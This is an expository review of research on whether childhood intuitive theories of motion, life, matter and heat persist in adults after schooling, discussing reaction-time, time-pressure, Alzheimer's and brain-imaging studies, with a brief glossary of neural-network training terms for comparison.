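# Do Early Intuitive Theories Survive Later Learning? Evidence from People and a Comparison with Trained AI Systems

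## What is an intuitive theory, and what was schooling expected to do to it?

An intuitive theory is an explanation of how some part of the world works that a person forms without being taught, usually in childhood. A young child who puts on a coat and feels warm may conclude that the coat produces heat. At school the child learns that the body makes the heat and the coat only keeps it in. Years later the same person knows the correct answer but still hesitates before calling the sentence "coats produce heat" false. Psychologists have timed such hesitations since the late 2000s, and they disagree about the cause. The childhood theory may persist and still produce an answer, or the delay may have a more ordinary explanation.

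According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, an intuitive theory is a coherent set of beliefs about a limited domain, such as the motion of objects, and almost always concerns causes. A list of facts, such as that dogs chase squirrels and chew on bones, becomes something like a theory when a person explains these habits by adding that dogs are predators descended from wolves. Intuitive theories have large gaps, and people often cannot state the ones they hold. *Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) applies the term to any network of explanatory beliefs that functions like a scientific theory, even if the person who holds it cannot put it into words or would not endorse it on reflection.

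### Four examples

One of the best-known intuitive theories is about motion. Many people think that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, and that throwing a ball puts a force into it. Rosalind Driver, introducing a journal issue on children's ideas about science, quotes the explanation "when you throw a ball up your force goes into it". In this view, the force then wears off and gravity takes over. *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (Vosniadou, 2019) compares this belief to the medieval theory of impetus, a force inside the object that sustains its motion. Newton's mechanics has no such force. After the ball leaves the hand, only gravity and a little air resistance act on it, and a moving object with no net force on it continues at a constant speed in a straight line.

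In astronomy, the intuitive theory is that the sun circles the Earth. The ground feels still, and the sun appears to cross the sky. Some children add that the sun spends the night behind the mountains. In the scientific account, the Earth spins once a day, which produces day and night, and travels around the sun once a year.

Young children also tend to equate life with self-propelled motion, and so to think that cars are alive and plants are not. Biologists instead define living things as those that grow, reproduce and sustain themselves through chemical activity, which includes plants but not cars.

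Finally, many children think of matter as whatever they can see or touch, which excludes air. In another of Driver's quotations, air "weighs nothing" because "it just floats about". *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes a classroom exercise that reveals the same idea in older primary pupils. The teacher asks them to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, then of half a grain, and so on. Most agree that at some point the rice weighs zero grams, and the teacher can then ask how weightless pieces add up to a pile that weighs two grams. In physics, matter has mass and takes up space however small or invisible it is.

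All four theories work well enough in everyday life. A person who wants a loaded cart to keep rolling does have to keep pushing it, because friction slows it down, and a farmer can plan the day on the assumption that the sun rises and sets.

### Adding facts and changing concepts

According to Carey, the reformers who rebuilt American science teaching in the 1960s, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, thought the problem was that pupils lacked scientific knowledge and were too young for abstract reasoning. Researchers later came to see the ideas pupils already had as the main barrier. Chi (2013) reports in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* that by 2008 more than 8,000 publications had described students' incorrect ideas and attempts to change them.

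Some learning consists of adding facts. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), Chi gives the example of a student who does not know that the human heart has four chambers. A teacher can supply this fact without the student having to give up an existing belief. False beliefs can be almost as easy to correct. Chi reports a study by de Leeuw in which 12 eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulation of the blood, such as that all blood vessels have valves. When the text they read directly contradicted a belief, they corrected it 71 percent of the time. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that being false does not by itself make a belief hard to change.

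The belief that a thrown ball contains a force is harder to correct. A student can hear a teacher deny it, and can learn the equation that relates force to mass and acceleration, yet still think about the throw in the same way. Carey attributes this to the concepts from which the student builds the belief. She argues that a preschooler who says cars are alive is using a different concept of life, one under which the statement is true, rather than misapplying the adult concept. Carey uses "conceptual change" to mean learning that revises the concepts themselves, rather than learning that adds facts stated in existing concepts. Chi uses the term more broadly and counts the correction of a single false belief as its mildest form, but the dispute over whether early theories survive is about revising the concepts themselves.

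### Why the old theory should have gone

When *American Psychologist* published Carey's earlier article, *Cognitive science and science education*, its editors stated that science education aims to replace students' existing ideas with new schemata, or organised bodies of knowledge. The classic accounts of conceptual change differ over how this replacement happens.

In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982) based their model of learning on the philosophy of science, particularly Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. They distinguish assimilation, in which a student handles something new with existing concepts, from accommodation, in which the student must replace or reorganise the central ones. Accommodation normally begins when the student loses faith in the old conception because it has left too many puzzles unsolved. The new conception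 must then make sense, seem plausible from the start and seem likely to open up further questions.

Their interviews about special relativity, with physics students and instructors, show how easily people avoid this. After reading a demonstration that two clocks can disagree, one student kept her belief in a single universal time by comparing time to potential energy, whose zero point anyone can choose. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods shorten but attributed it to perception. Both had assimilated the new theory to the old. A student who accommodated the new theory would have judged the old one a failure, adopted the new one in its place, and had no further reason to consult the old one.

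Carey describes how individual concepts change. Some split, as when Galileo separated average velocity from instantaneous velocity. Others merge, as when Galileo combined Aristotle's natural and violent motion into one concept. A concept may also keep its name and change its structure, as weight did when Newton made it a relation between objects instead of a property of one. Children's ideas about living things change in all these ways. The concepts of animal and plant merge into living thing. Carey first estimated that this happens by age ten, and later estimates put it by seven or eight. The preschooler's single idea of "not alive" splits into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Children first understand death as lying still, and later as the breakdown of the body's machinery.

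Splitting a concept gives the clearest reason to expect the old theory to vanish. In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser studied how children aged three to nine understand size, weight and density to find out what a concept is like before it splits. A child who has not yet separated weight from density has a single concept that combines "heavy" and "heavy for its size". According to the reference article *Learning Conceptual Change*, this parent concept is incoherent from the standpoint of the later theory and plays no part in it. If learners no longer have the concept, they can no longer form the beliefs that depended on it.

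According to Chi, the mistake is assigning a concept to the wrong category. People tend to treat heat, force, light and electricity as entities, meaning things or substances that can be contained, flow or run out, while physicists treat them as processes. Ordinary English such as "Close the door, you're letting all the heat out" reflects the entity view, as does a schoolteacher's statement that a coat keeps heat in. Chi holds that contradicting individual beliefs cannot correct this kind of mistake. For example, a pupil who hears that ice contains no cold substance may wonder what other substance it contains.

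Chi cites a study by Law and Ogborn in which students wrote computer programs to express their own rules of motion. When one student's program didn't give gravity as the cause of an apple's fall, as she had expected, she rewrote the rule several times but never questioned her assumption that every motion needs a cause that supplies force. In Chi's view, the learner must instead move the whole concept to another category, where it inherits different properties. This is hard when the learner lacks that category. Chi argues that most students have no concept of an emergent process such as diffusion, in which countless similar collisions produce a large-scale pattern without any single agent directing them. Once students move heat to its new category, they should stop inferring that a coat can produce it or that an ice cube can lack it.

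Vosniadou uses the term "framework theory" for the loose but fairly coherent set of presuppositions that children form before any science lessons, such as that the ground is flat. A child who hears that the Earth is round may keep this presupposition and picture the Earth as a pancake. Vosniadou calls such hybrids synthetic conceptions, and Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) treat them as ordinary products of children slowly fitting scientific information into their existing framework. Children arrive at a spherical Earth when they revise the presupposition itself, which removes the basis for the pancake model. Chi cites a 1992 study by Vosniadou and Brewer in which 12 of 20 children had arrived at the sphere by the fifth grade.

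Shtulman and Lombrozo, who argue that old and new theories coexist, slightly oversimplify when they read Carey, Chi and Vosniadou as all committed to replacement, meaning that the earlier structures cease to exist after the change. Posner and colleagues expected students to change gradually and piecemeal, and to keep many of their concepts even through a major reorganisation. Chi notes that adults easily borrow properties across categories when they use metaphors such as "he let out his anger", so an old way of classifying heat might remain usable for some purposes. Vosniadou wrote in 2019 that scientific belief systems do not necessarily replace framework theories and can exist beside them.

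These accounts were mainly meant to explain how a learner comes to accept a new theory. A learner can accept a new theory without losing the old one. Physicists who accept relativity, for example, still calculate with Newton's equations for anything slow. Researchers mostly assumed, without testing it directly, that the old theory was lost.

### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, of the University of California, Berkeley, disputes that people have an intuitive theory to lose. In *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"* (2018), he describes naive physics as a large stock of small intuitions called p-prims (phenomenological primitives). One is that more effort brings more result, and another is that when two influences compete, the stronger one determines the result unless they balance. He holds that it makes no sense to call such pieces true or false. Each works in some situations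 and fails in others, and small details determine which piece comes to mind.

His best-known illustration is a series of interviews with a student he calls J. When asked what happens to a ball tossed into the air, J correctly answered that after it leaves the hand, only gravity acts on it, slowing it and then bringing it down. But when the interviewer asked what happens at the peak of the toss, she brought in air resistance. She then added an upward force that exactly balances gravity at the top, and finally decided that this force came from the hand and faded as the ball rose. Within a few minutes she had arrived at something close to the impetus theory. Over later sessions the interviewer pointed out the contradictions and taught her the correct account directly. She learned to give it without mistakes, but still went back to the two-force version when asked to leave out one incidental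 part of her explanation. Another student, K, started with two forces, noticed the mistake under similar questioning, explained why she had changed her mind and never used the idea again.

More education does not simply remove such intuitions. DiSessa describes an experiment by Dufresne and colleagues in which university students watched several simulations of a ball rolling along a track with a dip and judged which looked most realistic. Engineering students chose correctly when they saw the ball alone. When a second ball rolled steadily along a level track beside it, they switched to a motion that none of them had found realistic before, and did much worse than social science students, whose judgments hardly changed. Interviews suggested that the engineering students had started attending to relative motion and wanted the two balls to "come out even". DiSessa's interpretation is that they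 had learned that balance matters in physics but not yet what balances.

DiSessa thinks intuitive knowledge comes in pieces and that learners build scientific concepts out of them, so he expects most of the pieces to last. For example, the intuition about balance that misled J is also a good starting point for understanding the conservation of energy. On this view, learning changes how the pieces fit together and which situations prompt people to use them. An expert who makes a mistake may have applied a sound intuition in the wrong situation, so the mistake is not evidence that a complete childhood theory has survived. The National Academies' *Taking Science to School* (2007) similarly described children's intuitive concepts as both resources and barriers in teaching.

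Vosniadou objects that scattered pieces of knowledge cannot account for the elaborate, theory-like ideas that resist teaching, and that even a simple piece about effort requires a child to already distinguish things that act from things that do not. In an empirical response, diSessa and colleagues (2004) re-examined Ioannides and Vosniadou's claim that children's ideas about force are coherent, and concluded that the ideas are neither chaotic nor strongly systematic.

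Shtulman and Lombrozo caution that someone who has studied physics may give inconsistent answers by alternating between two theories, each coherent in itself, so they would look for coherence in people with as little schooling in the subject as possible. J had plainly learned some physics, and her switching fits their description as well as it fits diSessa's. Her search for the second force is harder to fit to their description. She tried air resistance first and reached the force of the hand only by steps, which looks more like building an explanation than recalling one. But she is a single student, and by diSessa's own account an extreme case.

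### Three possible fates

Later learning might replace an early theory. The learner either turns the old theory into the new one or substitutes the new one for it, and can no longer use the old one. Learning might instead build the early theory into the later one, so that its parts keep working under a new organisation. Or the two theories might coexist and can produce competing answers to the same question. The psychologist Frank Keil drew a related contrast between new concepts that evolve out of older ones until every trace of the original may disappear, and new concepts that grow out of old ones and leave the old intact.

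Each possibility gives a different explanation for why the adult hesitates over "coats produce heat". Under replacement, the adult has only one account of coats, in which they insulate, so the delay must have another cause, such as the wording of the sentence. If the early theory has been built into the later one, the old link between coats and warmth is a useful part of the correct account, and the sentence has triggered it at the wrong moment. Removing that link would damage the adult's understanding of insulation. Under coexistence, the adult has two accounts that imply opposite answers and needs time to settle on one.

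A delay alone therefore cannot show whether an early theory survived. The outcome can also differ between theories and between people, as it did for J and K, who had the same lessons available. Some philosophers and psychologists go further than diSessa and doubt that people hold inner theories of any kind, which would mean there was never an early theory to survive.

### Some terms from AI

A comparable question arises about artificial neural networks. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. To train it, a program shows it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones and changes each number slightly to reduce the error, often repeating this millions of times. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a simple pattern may not be the one the designers intended. Suppose a network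 has to tell cows from camels, and nearly every cow in its training photographs stands on grass. Grass is then a proxy, meaning a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not do so elsewhere. Systems that act, such as game-playing agents, can similarly acquire proxy goals. New photographs of cows in meadows are in-distribution, meaning they are of the kind the network was trained on, and a network that relies on the grass will label them correctly. A photograph of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from the training photographs in a way that matters, and the network may label it a camel. Engineers also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can test an early checkpoint beside the finished network, whereas psychologists cannot test an adult beside the same person as a child.

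## Do early theories return when adults answer quickly?

Psychologists therefore look for traces of the childhood theory in how adults answer questions, usually by timing the answers. If adults still hold the old theory, they should be slower and make more mistakes on questions where it conflicts with science than on questions where the two agree. If the scientific theory has replaced the old one, both kinds of question should be equally hard.

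### The statement-verification task

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, applied this method to ten domains, or subject areas, using a statement verification task. A statement such as "coats produce heat" appears on a computer screen, and the participant presses one key for true and another for false. The computer records the answer and the time it took. The participant then rates how certain the answer was, mainly as a short rest before the next statement. The researchers ask participants to answer as quickly as they can while still being accurate. Participants see 200 statements, 20 for each domain, grouped by domain and in random order within each group.

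The statements come in groups of four that share a frame. One frame for heat is "[something] produces heat":

| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive theory agrees with science | Ovens produce heat | Rain produces heat |
| Intuitive theory disagrees with science | Pressure produces heat | Coats produce heat |

A child and a physicist would give the same answers about ovens and rain, but different answers about coats and pressure. Pressure does not feel like a source of heat, but squeezing a gas warms it, as happens when someone pumps up a bicycle tyre. Statements on which the two theories agree are called congruent, and those on which they disagree are called incongruent. Interference is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent statements compared with matched congruent ones.

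Comparing only ovens with coats would be a poor test because one statement is true and the other false, and people treat true and false statements differently whatever the subject. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports a later experiment with the same task, in which students judged 81 percent of the true statements correctly but only 69 percent of the false ones. This suggests that they leaned towards "true" when unsure. Participants also took longer over false statements, averaging 4.17 seconds against 3.88 for true ones.

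Because the test uses all four statements, these habits cannot produce interference. A participant who pressed "true" every time would be right about ovens and pressure and wrong about rain and coats, and so would score 50 percent on both the congruent and the incongruent statements. The extra time needed to reject a false statement also affects both types, once for rain and once for coats. The shared frame keeps the wording similar, since all four statements have the same verb and grammar, and the average length is nearly constant across the types, at about six words. The nouns still differ, though, and a student might hesitate over pressure only because it is a more abstract idea than an oven.

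### Results in ten domains

The 2011 sample had 65 undergraduates, only nine of whom were majoring in the natural sciences or planned to. The sample as a whole had taken an average of about two college courses in science or mathematics. People usually revise their early theories in the table's first five domains during the first decade of life, and in the other five during the second decade, if at all.

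| Domain | Correct on congruent | Correct on incongruent | Extra time on incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
| Heat | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
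| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 s |

The students were less accurate on incongruent statements in every domain. They were also slower on them in every domain, although the difference in speed for inheritance and mechanics was small enough to be due to chance.

The errors are hard to interpret. A student who never learned Newton's mechanics will make mistakes on incongruent statements about motion, but those mistakes don't show that an early theory survived later learning. On evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than chance on incongruent statements, and Shtulman and Valcarcel acknowledge that many high-school students never make the conceptual change in these subjects. Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. "Fire is composed of matter" counted as false, but a flame is largely hot gas, which is matter, so a student who knew some chemistry might have had a good reason to press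 "true".

The times for correct answers are better evidence, since a student who rejects "coats produce heat" has presumably used the scientific account. When Shtulman and Valcarcel left out the wrong answers, the lag remained in all eight domains where it had been reliable, and it became reliable in mechanics too. But a correct answer to a true-or-false question can be a guess. Students got only half of the incongruent mechanics statements right, so many of the slow correct answers may have come from students who were unsure. The results for fractions and physiology are more convincing, because in both domains students got more than 70 percent of the incongruent statements right and still took at least half a second longer over them.

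In a larger study in 2012, Shtulman and Valcarcel tested 150 college students on 200 statements, again from ten domains, according to Scientific American. Shtulman and Harrington report that these students had taken around three college-level science courses and that virtually all of them showed the effect. It appeared for 86 percent of the 50 concepts. It appeared both when people's intuitive category is too narrow, as when they exclude air from matter, and when it is too broad, as when they count fire as matter. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", as quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*.

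### Does interference fade with time?

Shtulman and Valcarcel expected theories that people had given up in early childhood to interfere less than theories they had given up as teenagers. They favour an account by the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson in which the old and new theories compete and people come to rely on the more useful one. On this account, people should rely more on a scientific theory the longer they have held it.

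The accuracy figures from 2011 fit this expectation. The gap between congruent and incongruent statements averaged 19 percentage points in the five domains that people revise early and 23 points in the other five. The response times do not clearly fit. Shtulman and Valcarcel state that the lag was 375 milliseconds in the early domains and 507 in the late ones, but the averages they print for each domain give about 376 and 300, which reverses the order. The students in Shtulman and Harrington's experiment also had a slightly longer lag in the early domains, about 410 milliseconds against 320. The response times are therefore not good evidence that interference fades over the years, although these comparisons could miss a real decline because the two sets of domains differ in many ways besides the age at which people revise them.

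### Theories or pieces?

A lag on a single statement could come from one isolated belief rather than a whole theory. Shtulman and Harrington raise this possibility and link it to diSessa's view that intuitive knowledge comes in pieces, but they favor theories for two reasons. First, participants were slower on incongruent statements for at least four of the five concepts in each domain, which Shtulman and Harrington take as a sign that the concepts are connected. Second, scientists showed the lag too, and Shtulman and Harrington doubt that scientists' beliefs about nature are fragmented.

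Neither reason is very strong. The researchers drew their statements from earlier studies of what students get wrong, so they could expect interference on most of the concepts whether or not the mistakes had a common source. DiSessa expects experts to keep their early intuitions, so the scientists' lag fits his view too. It would be more informative to know whether a student who is slow on one concept in a domain is also slower on that domain's other concepts than on concepts in other domains.

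### Comparing hurried and unhurried answers

Everyone who does the statement-verification task receives the same instruction to answer quickly, and the average answer in the 2011 study took almost four seconds. The results show that incongruent statements are harder at that pace, but not whether people would do better with more time or worse with less. To find out, researchers have to give some people less time than others.

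Kelemen and Rosset tested this in 2009 with teleological explanations, which explain a thing by its purpose. Young children use such explanations very freely. Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006) point out in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* that children say pens are for writing, but also that mountains are for climbing. Adults normally accept purposes for tools and body parts such as ears, but reject them for mountains and rain.

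In Kelemen and Rosset's first experiment, undergraduates judged whether statements were good or bad explanations. One group had to answer fast, another had a more generous limit and a third had no limit. The students with limits accepted more scientifically unwarranted explanations by purpose (an example from later work in the same line is "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life"). Their accuracy fell mainly on statements that offered a childlike explanation. They were no more prone to error than the third group on control statements, which suggests that haste had not simply made them careless about everything.

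In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito examine whether accepting more explanations by purpose under a time limit shows that people implicitly believe in those purposes. Researchers draw this inference from such results because a time limit leaves little room for reflection. But a hurried reader may accept "ferns grow in forests because they provide ground shade" after checking only that ferns grow in forests and provide shade, paying little attention to the word "because". The control statements rule this out only if some of them also joined two true facts with a false "because". Kelemen and Rosset did show that people answer differently when they hurry, which the statement-verification studies could not show, but it is less certain whether the hurried answer expresses a belief.

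In *From Knowledge to Intuition*, Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026) describe a project that examines when people judge counterintuitive scientific statements correctly on their first attempt. They use a two-response method, in which a person gives the first answer that comes to mind and then answers again after time to think. If many adults are right the first time, then the scientific answer has become their quick answer, and making people respond quickly would no longer reliably bring out the childhood theory.

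### Are plants alive?

Other experiments also put people under time pressure but use single words. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, showed undergraduates words and asked them to decide as fast as they could whether each one named a living thing. The living things included animals and plants. The nonliving things included stationary objects such as brooms, vehicles such as trucks, natural features such as boulders, and moving natural things such as rivers.

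The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with those that move than with those that stay still, and with natural things than with manufactured ones. Young children make mistakes about the same kinds of things.

*Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001) reports three earlier experiments of this kind, each with about 30 undergraduates. The word lists matched in average word frequency, length and number of syllables. Students took over 50 milliseconds longer to confirm that plants such as tulips and elms are living things than to confirm that animals such as robins and tigers are, and they were almost 10 percent less accurate. They also took about 50 milliseconds longer to reject moving natural things, such as an ocean or a blizzard, than inanimate things such as a napkin or a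 desk, and were over 12 percent less accurate. These lags are much shorter than those in the statement task, where people must read and understand a whole sentence.

The correct answer is "yes" for both tulips and tigers, so a habit of saying yes does not explain the difference between them, but familiarity with the category might. Goldberg notes that psychologists had long used the same kind of timing to show that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. Even an adult with no remaining trace of the childhood theory may consider a tiger a better example of a living thing than a tulip. Like the statement-verification studies, these experiments compare different items at a single, hurried pace, so they do not show how hurrying affects the answers.

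Rissman and Liu, in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, had 169 English-speaking Americans do a task of this kind twice, and found that some people reliably had more trouble than others with plants or with natural objects. An average lag may therefore combine people who still feel a strong pull from the early idea with people who feel little or none.

### Testing scientists

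Biology professors also show the lag, so weak scientific knowledge is probably not its only cause. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill repeated their experiment with professors who, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught college biology for an average of 25 years. The professors still had more difficulty with plants than with animals, although significantly less than the students had. They had no apparent advantage over the students with nonliving things.

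Biology professors know that an orchid is alive, so ignorance cannot explain their remaining difficulty. The improvement appeared for living things, which biologists think about constantly, but not for rivers and clouds, which they seldom have to classify. Long practice with particular material seems to weaken interference for that material more than a general scientific outlook does.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists to judge explanations that appeal to purpose under time pressure. The scientists accepted some unwarranted ones, for example that moss grows on rocks to keep the soil from washing away, or that the purpose of sunlight is to let plants photosynthesise. In a follow-up described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, humanities academics also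 accepted more such explanations when they had to hurry. They accepted fewer than college students did, and no more than the physical scientists. If scientific training were what suppresses these explanations, the scientists should have accepted fewer than the humanities academics. The result suggests instead that academics accept fewer because of long education of any kind, or because of the sort of person who becomes an academic.

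Shtulman and Harrington gave the 200 statements to ten science professors, 11 humanities professors and 27 people of similar age in other occupations. The science professors were the most accurate, and their accuracy depended least on whether a statement was congruent:

| Group | Drop in accuracy on incongruent statements | Extra time on incongruent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 s |
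| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Other occupations | 20 points | 0.72 s |

The differences in extra time between the groups were not statistically significant, and Shtulman and Harrington conclude that the scientists were as subject to the lag as everyone else. But the experiment included only ten science professors, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and their lag was a good deal shorter than that of either other group. The results show that scientists have a lag, but the sample is too small to establish that it is as long as other people's.

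It is also hard to treat these ten people as experts, because they came from biology, chemistry, geology, physics, psychology and kinesiology (the study of human movement), and all of them judged statements from all ten domains. A geologist who judges a statement about genes, or a psychologist who judges one about sound waves, may be relying on lessons from decades earlier, as a history professor would. The physical scientists who considered moss and soil were also outside their speciality. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that scientists probably keep the scientific theory well separated from the intuitive one in their own field and less well elsewhere, but averages across ten domains cannot test this.

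A few studies have tested experts on their own subject, and the biology professors are the clearest case. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which expert physicists watched moving objects vanish, then recalled where each had been. They tended to remember the object as further along its path than it was, and the remembered path fitted the impetus theory better than Newton's mechanics. This could reflect how human vision tracks moving things, which physics lessons may never change, rather than a belief about forces. Brain-imaging studies of physicists judging electric circuits also test people within their speciality. Together these results make it unlikely that interference occurs only where scientists' knowledge is limited, although the biology professors' results suggest that it is weaker where their knowledge is deepest.

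### Forty more years

Shtulman and Harrington also compared the professors and their contemporaries, 48 adults aged 50 to 87 with an average age of 65, with 104 college students whose average age was just under 20. The older adults had held their scientific theories for several decades longer and had far more opportunity to use them. If early theories weaken with disuse, the older adults should show less interference.

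Incongruent statements slowed the older adults more than they slowed the students, by 0.69 seconds compared with 0.36. Accuracy was about the same in the two groups, and incongruent statements lowered it by 16 points for the older adults and 18 for the students.

Older people are slower at most timed tasks, so a longer lag does not necessarily mean a stronger conflict. On congruent statements, which should cause no conflict, the older adults took about 4.5 seconds and the students about 3.5. If age slowed every response in the same proportion, the students' lag of 0.36 seconds would become roughly 0.46. Shtulman and Harrington measured a longer lag than that in the older adults, but ageing may slow people more on hard questions than on easy ones, and incongruent statements are harder for everybody.

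The average also depends heavily on fractions, where the older adults needed 2.1 extra seconds for incongruent statements such as "1/13 is greater than 1/30". Without fractions, their average lag falls to about 0.54 seconds and the students' to 0.31. The difference between the age groups was statistically significant in only four of the ten domains, and for genetics the students had the longer lag. The two groups also went to school some 45 years apart and learned different science. This evidence counts against the idea that a few more decades are enough to make early theories disappear, but it does not show that those theories regain strength in old age.

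### Childlike answers without a time limit

People with Alzheimer's disease can give childlike answers even when nobody is hurrying them. The disease gradually destroys memory and knowledge. If scientific knowledge only masks an early theory, people who lose that knowledge should return to the theory.

Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik reported such a case in 2007. As Shtulman and Harrington describe the study, the researchers offered patients two explanations for each of several natural phenomena, one physical and one by purpose. Some of the purposes were appropriate (eyes exist so that people and animals can see) and others were inappropriate (rain exists so that plants and animals have water). The patients were more likely than healthy people of similar age to accept the inappropriate purposes and to prefer them to physical explanations. Healthy students move towards the same judgments when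 they have to answer fast.

In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease* (2008), Zaitchik and Solomon asked patients what it means to be alive, asked them for examples of living things, and then named things for them to judge as alive or not. The patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing, and their examples were almost always animals. Most were animists, meaning that they attributed life to nonliving things such as the sun. Half attributed it even to things whose activity does not come from within, such as cars and lamps.

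These answers seem to reflect a problem with what the patients know about living things, not general confusion. In a further study, Zaitchik and Solomon gave Alzheimer's patients tasks that made similar mental demands but involved physical reasoning, and the patients showed no impairment.

It is less clear that the patients had returned to a theory they had kept since childhood. Someone who has lost the biological concept of life still has to answer the question, and the most obvious thing about animals is that they move. A patient could have reinvented the childhood theory from the same everyday evidence that first led to it, without having stored it in between. The patients' answers are consistent with both explanations.

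Zaitchik and Solomon report that many of the healthy older adults in their comparison group were animists too, and attributed life to things that act by themselves, such as the sun and fire. Shtulman and Harrington, however, summarise the group's answers as biologically informed. These adults had no dementia and no time limit. They may have gone back to the childhood idea late in life, or they may never have given it up, and we can't tell which without a record of what they believed at 20 or 40.

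## Do people have to hold the old theory back?

Many researchers explain the delays by inhibition, which means holding back a ready response to give another. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which someone sees the word "blue" printed in red and has to name the colour of the ink. Adults read so automatically that they must stop themselves from saying "blue". On the inhibition account, when an adult rejects "coats produce heat", the childhood answer similarly comes to mind and the adult has to hold it back before pressing the key for false.

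The claim that people must suppress the old theory is stronger than the claim that both theories survive. The two could survive and compete without a separate process that suppresses the losing one. People might choose the scientific answer because it gathers more support, and take longer to choose it when the childhood answer has nearly as much.

### The account in three steps

The inhibition account is a chain of three claims, which lead to different predictions.

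| Claim | Speed | Accuracy | Brain activity | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question activates both theories | Slower answers when the theories disagree | More errors when they disagree | Signs of conflict on incongruent items | No conflict in people who know only one theory |
| The intuitive answer is ready first | Intuitive errors come quickly | More intuitive errors under time pressure | Nothing distinctive | Less trouble for experts whose scientific answer has become just as quick |
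| A control process holds the intuitive answer back | Correct answers to incongruent items take extra time | Errors when control fails | More activity in control regions for correct answers than for intuitive errors | Fewer errors in people with better control |

The slow and inaccurate answers in the statement-verification task fit the first claim, and the finding that hurried students accepted more purpose-based explanations fits the second. Neither result shows whether people suppressed the old theory. To find out, researchers have used brain scans and tests of self-control.

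### Scanning physics students

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity. Researchers scan people during two kinds of task and subtract the activity in one from the activity in the other. Those who study intuitive theories look mainly at regions active when people succeed at Stroop tasks. These are two areas of the prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies deeper, between the two halves of the brain.

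In 2014 Masson and colleagues scanned two groups of students as they judged diagrams of simple electric circuits. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) describes one group as physics undergraduates with at least five college courses in the subject, and the other as arts and humanities undergraduates who had taken no physics at high school or college. A bulb needs a complete circuit to light, but many people think a single wire from a battery is enough. When the diagrams reflected this misconception, the physics students had more activity in all the frontal regions just mentioned. Masson and colleagues concluded that the misconception may never have gone away and that experts have to inhibit it, according to *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

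Brault Foisy and colleagues took the same approach in 2015, using films of falling objects to study the misconception that heavier objects fall faster. The physics students again had more activity in the outer frontal areas than the humanities students, but not in the anterior cingulate.

In both studies, the groups differed in much more than whether they were suppressing an idea. *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence* (Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the physics students judged 99 percent of the misleading circuits correctly and the humanities students 2 percent. For the misleading films, the figures were 94 and 4 percent. The physics students knew the relevant principles, recalled them and applied them, and any of this could have engaged the frontal lobes.

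The comparison items were also poor controls. The humanities students got only 4 percent of the comparison circuits and 2 percent of the comparison films right, so intuition must have misled them there too, which means the items were not truly congruent. The physics students did slightly worse on the comparison circuits, at 93 percent, than on the misleading ones, so the misleading circuits gave them no special difficulty.

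Comparing the films within each group avoids the differences in education, and for the falling objects the result is the opposite of what the inhibition account predicts. Dumontheil and colleagues list the brain areas where activity rose most when students watched misleading films instead of the others. For the physics students, who would have had an idea to hold back, these areas were towards the back of the brain. For the humanities students, who accepted that idea, they included one in the right frontal lobe.

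### Physicists with doctorates

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues used better controls and tested people with far more training. They scanned 25 people with physics doctorates, most of them university professors, while they judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. Each incongruent statement had a congruent partner on the same concept, and the two types had almost the same average length.

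| | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, correct | 96.3% | 80.6% | 15.7 points |
| Physics, time | 3,542 ms | 4,181 ms | 639 ms |
| Biology, correct | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 points |
| Biology, time | 3,182 ms | 3,455 ms | 273 ms |

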